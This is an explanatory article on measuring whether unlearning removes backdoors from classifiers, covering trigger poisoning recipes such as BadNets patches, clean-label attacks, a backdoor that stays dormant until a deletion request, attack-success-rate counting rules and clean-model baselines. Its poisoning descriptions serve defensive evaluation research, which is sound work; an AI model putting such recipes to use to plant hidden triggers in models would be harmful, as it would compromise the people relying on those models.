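# How to measure whether unlearning has removed a backdoor from a model

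## Backdoors, unlearning and what counts as removal

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output chosen in advance by an attacker whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Otherwise, the model works normally. Backdoor unlearning is the attempt to remove that behaviour, ideally without training a new model from scratch. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. The usual test is to add the attacker's pattern to some test inputs and count how often the model still gives the attacker's label. Whether a low count means that the backdoor is gone depends on what "gone" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

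### How a backdoor gets in

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds and so on), with 50,000 training images. An attacker who can tamper with the training set could pick 500 images from the other nine classes, paste the same small coloured square into the corner of each, and change their labels to "airplane". Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit the labels, and the square is the only feature of those 500 images that predicts their label, so the network learns to associate the square with "airplane". The trained network labels a photograph of a dog "dog", but labels the same photograph "airplane" when the square is added to the corner.

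The square is the trigger and "airplane" is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. That is plenty. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a patch, and the resulting network put about 95% of triggered test images in the target class while its accuracy on ordinary images was 92.7%. (They evidently left true members of the target class out of the count, since networks without the backdoor scored only 1–2%.)

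The recipe dates from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained road-sign detectors on photographs where some signs had an added sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower). Each of the three detectors classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector trained without the backdoor. When the researchers put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They were worried about outsourced training, because a customer who pays somebody else to train a network will probably check its accuracy on ordinary images, and a backdoored network passes that check.

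An attack that changes labels, as both of these do, is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct and anyone who compares them with the images finds no mismatch. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker, who can submit data but not control its labels. For example, an attacker can submit malware files, but antivirus tools label them.

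Triggers can also be static or input-specific. A static trigger, like the coloured square, is the same for every input. For an input-specific trigger, a function computes a different pattern for each image. One copy of the patch is enough to test a repaired model for a static trigger, but testing for an input-specific one requires the attacker's function or a good reconstruction of it.

Most of the evidence on defences comes from the easy end of this range. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only dirty-label attacks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

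### What unlearning tries to do

In most of machine learning, "unlearning" means data deletion. A person asks a company to delete their records, and the company's model should end up as though it had never seen them. Backdoor unlearning has a different goal, which *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) describes as removing a behaviour of the deployed model, the link from trigger to target class, while preserving accuracy on everything else, including genuine members of the target class.

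A method can meet one of these goals and fail the other. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that developers can usually identify only a fraction of the manipulated data, and that the data they miss can preserve the harmful behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this for a defender who had found 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining from scratch on all the remaining data fully removes the influence of the known 10%, but it left attack success at 76–100% across three kinds of trigger. Editing a single layer of the network, which doesn't guarantee deleting any data's influence, reduced attack success to 1.5–7.8%.

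"Retrained" is ambiguous in this literature. A model retrained without the poisoned data that a defender found may still have the backdoor. A clean reference model has the same design but is trained without any of the poisoned data. Researchers can build this reference model because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model usually can't.

Methods for removing backdoors fall into a few families. Retraining discards the poisoned samples the defender has identified and trains the model again, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Fine-tuning on triggered inputs adds the trigger, or a reconstruction of it, to correctly labelled images and continues training until the trigger stops affecting the output. Adversarial unlearning does not require a known trigger. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues,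 2021) frames it as a minimax problem on a small set of clean data, in which one step searches for the most harmful input changes and the other adjusts the weights to withstand them. Pruning looks for the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor and sets their weights to zero. Edits at inference leave the weights unchanged and alter the network's internal features as it processes each input, for instance by moving features that look suspicious towards a neutral average.

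The methods a defender can use depend largely on what data they have. Aramandla (2024), in *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, sorted nine methods by the data they required. Four needed identified poisoned samples, and five needed only clean ones.

### Three meanings of "removed"

In the least demanding sense, a backdoor is removed when the known trigger no longer works, for example when few test images with the original square pasted on them are still classified as "airplane". The residual attack success rate, measured after unlearning, captures only this. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that it falls well short of removal. On their account, a backdoored network maps many different input patterns to the same internal region, which leads to the target class, so blocking the original pattern leaves other routes open. They searched for alternative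 triggers and found some that still worked after a defence had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. Such triggers might also exist in a clean network, since every network has small input changes that push it towards a wrong label. They therefore check whether a new trigger shifts the internal features in the same direction as the old one did.

A stricter definition of removal requires the model to behave like one that was never poisoned, on both clean and triggered inputs. This excludes some models with an attack success rate of zero. A model that never predicts "airplane" fails because it gets real airplanes wrong. A model that labels every triggered dog "cat" fails because the square still causes far more errors than it would in a clean model.

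In the strictest sense, a backdoor is removed only when nothing inside the model makes it easy to restore. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign detector that were active only when the sticker was in the picture. If a repair cut the connections from those neurons to the output, the sticker would no longer affect the label, but the neurons would still detect it, and a little training could reconnect them.

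Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For any model *g* and original model *f*, one can build a third model that gives exactly the same outputs as *g* on every input and whose hidden layer also contains all the features of *f*, connected to the output by weights of zero. If *g* is a clean reference model and *f* is the backdoored one, no test of the third model's outputs can distinguish it from the clean model, yet it still contains everything the backdoored model had learned about the trigger.

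That construction is artificial, but trained networks come close to it. Min and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found the same weakness in existing purification methods. They used a retuning test, which briefly retrains the repaired model on data that includes a few poisoned images, and the backdoor came back after one to ten training steps.

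Even this strictest meaning of removal requires a comparison with a clean model. An attacker can teach a backdoor to a clean model with enough poisoned examples, so "easy to restore" has to mean easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain, need the same comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call zero "the wrong target" because a probe can pick up some signal in a clean model too.

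Which meaning of removal a defender needs depends on how the model will be used. If outsiders will only send it inputs, what matters is how it behaves, on inputs beyond those with the original trigger as well. If someone will later fine-tune it on unvetted data, leftover backdoor features become a practical danger.

### Complete backdoor unlearning

The requirement that an unlearned model behave like a clean one has a formal statement. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe a model's history as three tasks in sequence: it learns the clean task, then the backdoor, then the unlearning task. (A poisoned network really learns the first two from one mixed dataset. The reordering is an assumption, which they defend on the ground that the two tasks interfere little with each other.)

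In slightly simplified notation, let $f_c$ be the model trained only on the clean task and $f_u$ the model after unlearning, where $f(x)$ stands for the model's output scores on input $x$. Let $X_c$ be the clean inputs and $X_b$ the triggered ones. The distance between the two models on a set of inputs $X$ is

$$\Delta(X)=\sum_{x\in X}\lVert f_u(x)-f_c(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Unlearning is complete when

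$$\Delta(X_c)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(X_b)=0 .$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the conditions mean that $f_u(x)=f_c(x)$ for every clean input and every triggered input. The unlearned model therefore gives the same outputs that a never-poisoned model would give, on images both with and without the trigger.

These conditions do not refer to the target class or require an attack success rate of zero. Suppose a tester puts the square on 900 images from the nine classes other than "airplane", and the clean model labels 12 of them "airplane" anyway, perhaps because the square hides a telling detail or because the pictures were ambiguous. A completely unlearned model must label the same 12 images "airplane". A model that labelled none of the 900 "airplane" would differ from the clean model on those 12, so $\Delta(X_b)$ would be above zero and the model would fail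 the definition. Its attack success rate would be lower than the clean model's, a sign that the repair had done something other than restore normal behaviour.

Triggers can disturb clean models too. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on road signs, the average accuracy of their honestly trained detector fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. In their original account of the attack, they described a backdoored model as one whose predictions on triggered inputs differ from those of an honestly trained model. Zhu and colleagues' definition requires that difference to disappear.

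Read literally, the definition is too strict because it requires the unlearned model to match a clean model exactly. Two clean networks that start from different random weights will disagree on some images, so even a second clean model would fail this test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deal with the same problem by training several clean models and checking whether the unlearned one falls within their range, which is probably the sensible way to read the definition too.

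In another respect the definition is too loose, despite the word "complete", because it constrains only the model's outputs on inputs in $X_c$ and $X_b$. A model that still computes the old features but gives them zero weight would satisfy it, and so might a model that still responds to a trigger nobody included in $X_b$. Zhu and colleagues evidently want more than their definition requires, because they also test whether their repaired models withstand attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

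### Where "back to random guessing" comes from

Many papers instead call a backdoor removed once its success rate has fallen to the level of random guessing. Much of that language comes from work on data deletion, where people plant backdoors to test whether data has been deleted. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a way for users to check whether a company has deleted their data. A user marks some of their own data with a private trigger, such as four randomly chosen pixels, and gives those samples a randomly chosen target label. After asking the company to delete the data, the user sends the model triggered inputs. If the model keeps returning the target label, the company has probably kept the data in training. With 5% of users taking part and half of their data marked, 30 queries were enough to bring the rates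 of false accusations and missed violations each below one in a thousand. For users whose data the model had never seen, the backdoor's success rate stayed around 10% on ten-class tasks, which the paper describes as the accuracy of a random guess.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, covers several variants. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) treats a rate near random prediction as a sign that the model never trained on the marked data, but also shows that a dishonest provider can deceive the check.

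Random guessing is a reasonable benchmark in that setting because each user draws a target label at random. If test images from every class are included, any model's predictions match the target 10% of the time, averaged over ten equally likely targets. An attacker has a single target class, so this averaging doesn't apply, and a model without the backdoor may predict that class much more or less than 10% of the time.

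## Measuring attack success before and after unlearning

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that a model puts in the target class. Testers measure it on the backdoored model, then again on the same inputs after unlearning. Papers differ in which inputs they count. This matters most when the rate is low, so it mainly affects the rate measured after unlearning.

### The procedure

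A tester starts with labelled inputs that played no part in training or repairing the model, and adds the trigger to each one as the attacker would. The next step is to choose which true classes to count. The tester then runs the model and divides the number of counted inputs that received the target label by the total number counted. (For free text, the tester also needs a rule for deciding when an output counts as the attacker's.)

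The test inputs should be new to the model. If a model has memorised particular training images along with their false labels, testing on those images can overstate how well the trigger works. Testing on images used for unlearning can understate it, because a repair that trains on triggered images with corrected labels may teach the model the right answers for those images while it still responds to the trigger on new ones.

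Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, tested their unlearning method on each dataset's own test images, which they kept separate from the data used for unlearning. The method first trains the model on randomly mislabelled clean images, so that it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, and then trains it on correctly labelled ones to restore the ordinary task. They used 0.1% of the training data for the first step and 10% for the second. On one CIFAR-10 network, with a trigger that imitates a reflection, ASR fell from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.1% to 92.1%.

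### Two counting rules

Suppose the test set has $n$ inputs, where input $x_i$ has true class $y_i$, and the target class is $t$. Let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $\hat{y}(x)$ the label that the model predicts for $x$. One rule excludes inputs that truly belong to the target class:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{excl}}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t \text{ and } \hat{y}(T(x_i))=t\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t\}} .$$

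The other rule counts every input:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{incl}}=\frac{\#\{i:\ \hat{y}(T(x_i))=t\}}{n} .$$

Let $\pi$ be the class prior, the share of test inputs that truly belong to the target class, and let $a$ be the share of those inputs that the model labels $t$ when they carry the trigger. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{incl}}=(1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{excl}}+\pi a .$$

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class, so $\pi$ is 10%. Say the target is "airplane", and the backdoored model gives that label to 95% of the triggered non-airplanes and 99% of the triggered airplanes. ASR is then 95% if the tester excludes airplanes and 95.4% if the tester includes them. After unlearning, the model gives the label to 90 of the 9,000 non-airplanes and 930 of the 1,000 airplanes, so ASR is 1% without airplanes and 10.2% with them. Someone comparing two papers that used different rules could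 conclude that one method worked ten times better than the other. With 200 equally common classes, the two rules can differ by at most half a percentage point.

Excluding the target class is the better default, because an attacker gains nothing when a model labels an airplane "airplane". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, explicitly count only triggered inputs from other classes. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that also tests repair methods, defines ASR as accuracy on triggered test data with the "corresponding labels changed to the target label". This definition doesn't mention an exclusion, so taken literally it includes inputs that already belong to the target class.

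Other definitions are more ambiguous. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) counts triggered inputs "misclassified as the target". A real airplane can't be misclassified as an airplane, so images that truly belong to the target class can't count as successes, but they might still be included in the total. If they are, even a perfect attack on CIFAR-10 scores only 90%.

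*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs 12 attacks against 16 defences, also defines ASR without saying that the target class is excluded, but a condition it states elsewhere implies this. It requires that ASR and the share of triggered inputs given their *original* label add up to no more than 1. If the target class is "airplane", this always holds for triggered images of dogs, because the model can't label the same image both "airplane" and "dog". But a triggered airplane labelled "airplane" would count towards both figures. If airplanes made up 10% of the test images, a clean model that made no mistakes would have an ASR of 10% and give 100% of the images their original label, for a total of 110%. The condition is therefore guaranteed only if the target class is left out.

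Sometimes only the score of a model retrained without the poison indicates whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts inputs that already belong to the target class. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) studies federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. One client put a small white square on handwritten digits from MNIST and labelled them all "9". The researchers aimed to reduce ASR to near-random guessing, or 10%, but their retrained model scored 0.11%. About a tenth of the digits are genuine 9s, so a good model would have scored around 10% if the count had included them, and evidently it didn't. Their unlearned model averaged 10.14%, which is almost exactly the stated aim but about ninety times the retrained model's score.

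The attack success rates in *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) probably include test samples that already belonged to the target class. Han, Zhu and colleagues write that they exclude such samples "during the backdoor attack", yet their retrained models scored about 9% on MNIST, where the target was "8". Those models classified about 96% of ordinary digits correctly, so they are unlikely to have mistaken 9% of the other digits for 8s. The exclusion probably applied only to the poisoning of the training data. If the test did include real 8s, the 0.0% that the unlearned model scored before any further training means that it had also stopped recognising 8s that carried the trigger.

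### Other choices that change the result

Some backdoors work only on inputs from certain source classes. Both attacks that Zhu, Tang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 required a source class, so they picked one at random and measured ASR only on triggered images from that class. If they had counted images from all nine non-target classes, a backdoor that worked on every source-class image and no others would have scored 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11%, which is close to the result of random guessing.

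An attack can also have several targets. For instance, it might shift every class to the next one, so that the model labels airplanes as cars and cars as birds. The tester then has to compare each prediction with the target for that input's class. Counting only predictions of a single label would again give a success rate of about 11% for a backdoor that worked perfectly.

The tester should also choose the trigger carefully, because a fainter pattern or a patch in a different place may not activate the backdoor. Han and colleagues put their trigger only on the right half of each image because, in their setting, two parties each hold one half, and a patch on the left would have tested something else. The attacker may even use one version of the trigger in training and another at test time, as in AdapBlend, an attack that *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* includes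 in its experiments. The tester should use the test-time version and keep it the same before and after unlearning. Otherwise, a fall in ASR might come from the change of trigger.

*RAB* (2020), which proposes a training method with provable guarantees against some backdoors, tests it only on triggered inputs where the attack succeeded against an ordinarily trained model. That model's accuracy on these inputs is therefore 0% by construction. This focuses the comparison on inputs where the attack is known to work, but it hides how often the attack originally worked, since 45% and 95% would look the same. It also misses any input on which only the defended model fails.

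Chance also affects attack success. Attackers usually choose which images to poison at random, and *BackdoorBench* reports large fluctuations in attack performance when researchers repeat the same attack. The choice of images mattered more at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%. The results of repairs also vary between runs. In their survey of defences, Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same patch attack. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. Balordi and colleagues repeated their test 20 times, and the standard deviation of their residual ASR (10.35 points) was larger than its mean, which makes a single run of a method like that close to uninformative.

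### Did the backdoor work in the first place?

A low ASR after unlearning is evidence of removal only if ASR was high before. This needs checking because attacks often fail. Abad and colleagues trained networks of four designs, without any defence, on data poisoned by five well-known attacks. The table gives the range of average ASR across the four designs.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
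|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (pasted patch) | 99.91–99.99% | 97.41–99.33% | 79.66–83.28% |
| Blended (transparent overlay) | 99.96–100% | 37.02–99.46% | 84.67–90.78% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 54.36–99.92% | 34.15–47.87% | 47.91–68.14% |
| AdvDoor (adversarial pattern) | 2.74–5.85% | 95.76–99.96% | 0–0.07% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.07–0.17% | 47.19–83.96% | 0.22–1.72% |

Narcissus had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.1% on MNIST with no defense, so a repair method that didn't change the model at all would also have ended with an ASR of about 0.1%. The researchers describe both Narcissus and AdvDoor as ineffective on MNIST, and they omitted some of the affected results from their comparisons.

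An attack's success rate on one dataset does not reliably predict its success rate on another. AdvDoor succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-100 but almost never on ImageNet-1K. Narcissus also failed on ImageNet-1K, plausibly because a clean-label attacker can poison at most the whole target class, which is a tiny share of the data when there are 1,000 classes.

Some papers check that an attack works before testing a defence against it. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* confirms that each attack achieves a high ASR, with accuracy above 90% on ordinary images. Zhu, Tang and colleagues also treat high accuracy together with high ASR as the sign of a working attack. Neither paper sets a minimum ASR, and intermediate cases like WaNet on CIFAR-100 are hard to interpret. That backdoor works on a third to a half of inputs, so unlearning has something to remove, but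 the ASR can't fall nearly as far as it can for BadNets. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the ASR after unlearning.

A higher poisoning rate doesn't necessarily make a test harder. *BackdoorBench* tried several defences that fine-tune the model on a small clean dataset. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 10%, the ASR that remained after these defences first increased and then fell sharply. The paper suggests this is because fine-tuning changes a model only to the extent that the model gets the clean data wrong. In the case it examined, the model backdoored at a 5% poisoning rate was 99% accurate on the fine-tuning data, so training barely changed its weights. At a 10% poisoning rate, the model was 92% accurate, and fine-tuning changed it much more. A paper that tests only at 10% may therefore make fine-tuning look more effective than it is.

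Measuring the attack success rate before unlearning can reveal a backdoor, but a low rate doesn't rule one out. Zhao and colleagues built a backdoor that stays dormant until the model's owner grants a request to delete certain training images. On CIFAR-10, deleting those images raised the rate from 12.7% to 87.9%.

### Clean accuracy and recovery accuracy

ASR records whether the model gives the attacker's label. Two other measurements show whether it gives the right one. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that it labels correctly:

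$$\text{recovery accuracy}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t \text{ and } \hat{y}(T(x_i))=y_i\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t\}} .$$

This version excludes inputs from the target class, so that recovery accuracy and $\text{ASR}_{\text{excl}}$ cover the same inputs. The model then gives each triggered input the target label, its true label or another wrong label, so the three shares add up to 100%.

After unlearning, a model can still mislabel a large share of triggered inputs, even if it no longer gives them the attacker's target label. In the experiment by Balordi and colleagues, unlearning cut ASR from 99.99% to 10.14%, but recovery accuracy reached only 57.41%. The model gave the remaining 32% or so of triggered digits a wrong label other than "9", the attacker's target. For the retrained model, that share was under 1%.

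*BackdoorBench* found that this third share tends to grow with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through road signs (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). The paper suggests that the right label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Ordinary mistakes must explain part of the trend, though. The same network trained on clean data was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10 and only 58% accurate on Tiny ImageNet, so many triggered Tiny ImageNet images would have received a wrong label anyway. Recovery accuracy is therefore easier to interpret next to the same model's clean accuracy.

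Metric names are inconsistent across papers. "Backdoor accuracy" means ASR in one of these papers and recovery accuracy in another, so 10% is a good result in the first and a very poor one in the second.

| What it measures | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Triggered inputs given the target label | Attack success rate (most papers); backdoor accuracy (Han and colleagues) |
| Triggered inputs given their true label | Recovery accuracy (*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*); robust accuracy (*BackdoorBench*); backdoor accuracy (Balordi and colleagues) |
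| Ordinary inputs given their true label | Clean accuracy (most papers); benign accuracy, shortened to BA (Zhao and colleagues) |

Some papers combine these figures into one score, which can conceal an attack that never worked. Zhu, Tang and colleagues use a score called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy after}-\text{ASR after}}{\text{clean accuracy before}} .$$

ASR before unlearning appears nowhere in it. Take one of the MNIST networks on which Narcissus failed, with a clean accuracy of 99.05% and an ASR of 0.07%. A method that did nothing at all to this network would earn a Fidelity of 99.9%. (This didn't affect the original CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments, where ASR started at or near 100%.)

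*BackdoorBench* uses the defence effectiveness rate, which does include the earlier ASR:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\ \text{drop in ASR})-\max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy})+1}{2} .$$

An unchanged model scores 0.5 on this measure, whatever the attack, so 0.5 is the bottom of the useful range. The score still does not measure how the model classifies triggered inputs once they stop getting the target label. *BackdoorBench* therefore adds a companion score that replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in recovery accuracy.

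### What papers actually report

In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, attack success rate (ASR) was the most common metric. About 65% of the defences published at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported it, while only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a method that only detects poisoned samples may report detection rates instead. But a low ASR without clean accuracy is nearly useless for judging a method that changes the model, because a model that never predicts the target class also has a low ASR.

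The survey also found that many papers don't report how successful the attack is without a defence, which is the "before" figure. Without it, readers can't tell whether the repair worked or the attack had failed to begin with.

Most of the papers don't discuss how their defence affects a model that has no backdoor, though more have done so over the years, often vaguely. Defenders need this information because they often don't know whether a suspicious model has a backdoor, and may apply a defence to one that doesn't. When Abad and colleagues applied defences to unpoisoned CIFAR-100 networks, several did serious harm. Undefended networks averaged between 72% and 91% accuracy, depending on the design. Average accuracy was 39.6% after the adversarial unlearning method of Zeng and colleagues, and 3.6% after another defence, AIBD. The researchers used default settings and acknowledge that tuning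 might have improved the results. When Zhu, Tang and colleagues ran their own method on four clean CIFAR-10 networks, however, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average.

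## What a model without the backdoor would score

Testers need to compare the attack success rate (ASR) after unlearning with the rate a clean model would produce on the same triggered inputs. The clean model's rate is seldom zero. On a ten-class problem, it might be 10%, 0.1% or another value, depending on which inputs the tester counts and how the trigger affects a clean model.

### Deriving the baseline

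Suppose a tester runs a clean reference model on the triggered test set. As before, $\pi$ is the class prior, the target class's true share of the test inputs. Let $r$ be the clean model's recall, the share of triggered target-class inputs it labels correctly. Let $e$ be the natural target rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes it misclassifies as the target class.

Correctly labelled target-class inputs then make up a share $\pi r$ of the test set, and inputs mistaken for the target make up a share $(1-\pi)e$. If the tester counts every input, the clean model scores

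$$b_{\text{incl}}=\pi r+(1-\pi)e .$$

If the tester leaves out inputs that truly belong to the target class, only the mistakes remain:

$$b_{\text{excl}}=e .$$

For the CIFAR-10 test images with "airplane" as the target, suppose the clean model labels 95% of the triggered images in every class correctly, and its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong labels. Then $e$ is 5% divided by nine, or 0.56%. The model labels 950 real airplanes and 50 other images "airplane", which is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Without the real airplanes, the rate is 50 out of 9,000, or 0.56%.

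Under these assumptions, the 10% doesn't depend on how good the model is. With $K$ equally common classes and accuracy $A$, the natural target rate is $(1-A)/(K-1)$, so

$$b_{\text{incl}}=\frac{A}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-A}{K-1}=\frac{1}{K}.$$

A model with 60% accuracy would also score 10% if the tester counted every image. But its natural target rate would be 4.4%, eight times that of the better model. So a tester who excludes the target class can't work out the baseline from the number of classes alone.

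Real networks sometimes match this arithmetic closely. In the MNIST experiment by Balordi and colleagues, the retrained network correctly classified 99.14% of triggered digits from the nine non-target classes and misclassified the other 0.86%. Dividing 0.86% by nine predicts a natural target rate of 0.096%, and the measured rate was 0.11%.

### Unbalanced and two-class test sets

Suppose airplanes make up 40% of the test images and the model's recall and natural target rate stay the same. If the tester counts every image, real airplanes contribute 38 percentage points and other images mistaken for airplanes add 0.33, for a score of 38.3%. If the tester excludes airplanes, the score is still 0.56%. The chance rate, one divided by the number of classes, is 10%, which matches neither score.

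Mistakes are less likely to be evenly spread here, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to mistake other images for the common class. If half of the mistakes on non-airplane images were "airplane" predictions, the natural target rate would be 2.5% and the score with every image counted would be 39.5%.

Suppose an attacker wants a spam filter to let through spam containing a certain phrase, so the target class is "legitimate". In the test set, 80% of the messages are legitimate, and a clean filter recognises 99% of those but lets through 10% of the spam. Because there are only two classes, every spam message the filter misclassifies gets the target label, so the natural target rate is the share of spam it misses, 10%. If legitimate messages are counted too, the rate is $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.10$, or 81.2%.

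| Test set | Chance rate | Class prior | Clean model, target class excluded | Clean model, every input counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally common classes | 10% | 10% | 0.56% | 10% |
| Ten classes, 40% of inputs in the target class | 10% | 40% | 0.56% | 38.3% |
| Spam filter, 80% of messages legitimate | 50% | 80% | 10% | 81.2% |

### The argument for the class prior

A model that ignores the trigger labels a triggered input exactly as it labels the same input without the trigger. If it labels ordinary inputs in about the right proportions, the target label's share of the triggered inputs returns to the class prior. On a balanced ten-class test set that is 10%. Random guessing would also score 10%, but if the target label is "airplane", the clean model gets that score mostly by recognising the real airplanes.

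The match is exact only when

$$\pi(1-r)=(1-\pi)e ,$$

which means that the model misses as many real members of the target class as it wrongly adds. In the example with 40% airplanes, it misses airplanes amounting to 2% of the test set and wrongly adds only 0.33%, so it scores 1.7 points below the class prior. That is close enough for a rough check.

The argument fails if the tester excludes the target class. None of the remaining inputs then belong to that class, so only the model's mistakes contribute to the score. (Setting $\pi=0$ in the first formula gives $e$.) Even when the target class is included, the chance rate equals the class prior only if that class has exactly an average share of the inputs. So 10% is a reasonable baseline for a balanced ten-class test that counts every input, but for few other tests.

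### What a wrong baseline lets through

Suppose a tester excludes airplanes but accepts 10% as clean. Let $f$ be the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still fires, and suppose the model behaves like a clean one on the rest. Then

$$\text{ASR}=f+(1-f)e .$$

With an ASR of 10% and a natural target rate of 0.56%, $f$ is 9.5%. The attack succeeds on 900 of the 9,000 images, about 855 because the backdoor fires and the other 45 because of ordinary mistakes. An attacker who can keep trying new photographs would need about ten attempts on average to succeed.

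Balordi and colleagues made this mistake when they aimed for 10% on MNIST. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) also aimed for the level of random guessing in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*. In their federated experiments, one client had poisoned all its data, and they removed that client's influence without retraining. In one MNIST experiment, ASR after unlearning was 12.36%, and they describe rates of this size as near random chance for ten classes. The model they retrained without the malicious client had an ASR of 1.49%.

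Accepting the chance rate causes a larger error when there are fewer classes. If the spam filter's tester excluded legitimate messages and accepted a 50% attack success rate, the backdoor could still be firing on 44% of triggered spam. With 100 balanced classes, the chance rate is 1%, so a backdoor that passed the test could be firing on less than 1% of triggered inputs.

A baseline can also be too low. If the tester counts real airplanes but sets the baseline at 0.56%, a clean model scores 10% and fails. A model can then pass only by failing to recognise most of the real airplanes.

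### When the trigger changes a clean model's answers

A model's accuracy on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to its natural target rate, which is measured on triggered inputs. A trigger patch can hide the part of an object that distinguishes it from the target class. It can also act as an adversarial pattern, an input change that pushes networks towards a particular wrong label whether or not anyone has poisoned them. Some attacks, such as AdvDoor, deliberately use these patterns as triggers.

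Suppose the trigger raises a clean model's rate from 0.56% to 8%. A repaired model that also scores 8% with the trigger has no measurable backdoor left, but a tester who relied on the arithmetic above would conclude that it still has one.

Retrained models sometimes score much higher than they would if their mistakes were spread evenly. Jin and colleagues used a white patch of 5×5 pixels on MNIST, one of 7×7 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and a 10×10 trigger covering about a tenth of the picture on CIFAR-10. The target was always the dataset's first class. They don't say whether they excluded that class, but the low score on MNIST implies that they did for at least that dataset. The predictions below assume exclusion throughout and use each retrained model's accuracy on ordinary images.

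| Dataset | Clean accuracy of the retrained model | Predicted natural target rate | ASR of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.34% | 0.41% | 3.12% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.60% | 1.5% | 4.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.14% | 3.9% | 12.32% |

The measured rates are three to eight times the predictions. The trigger could be responsible, or the models might confuse the first class with others unusually often even without it. In FashionMNIST, the first class is "T-shirt/top", which networks readily confuse with "shirt". Testing the retrained models on the same images without the trigger would distinguish these explanations. A clean model's score on the triggered images includes both effects, so it is a better reference than any formula.

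Shen, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison into a metric in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing* (2022). They studied triggers that consist of a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a fixed word. Adding such a trigger requires rewriting the whole sentence, and a rewritten sentence can mislead a classifier that has no backdoor. They concluded that the backdoor was not the main reason for these attacks' high success rates. They proposed measuring the ASR difference, which is the poisoned model's ASR minus the clean model's. They wanted to judge how strong an attack was, but the same subtraction works after unlearning.

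### What retrained models score in practice

Federated unlearning research is a useful source of baselines because researchers routinely retrain a model without the client they want to remove. If that client supplied all the poison, the retrained model is a clean reference. In *Federated Unlearning*, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) called retraining the "gold standard" and judged their method by how closely it matched retraining.

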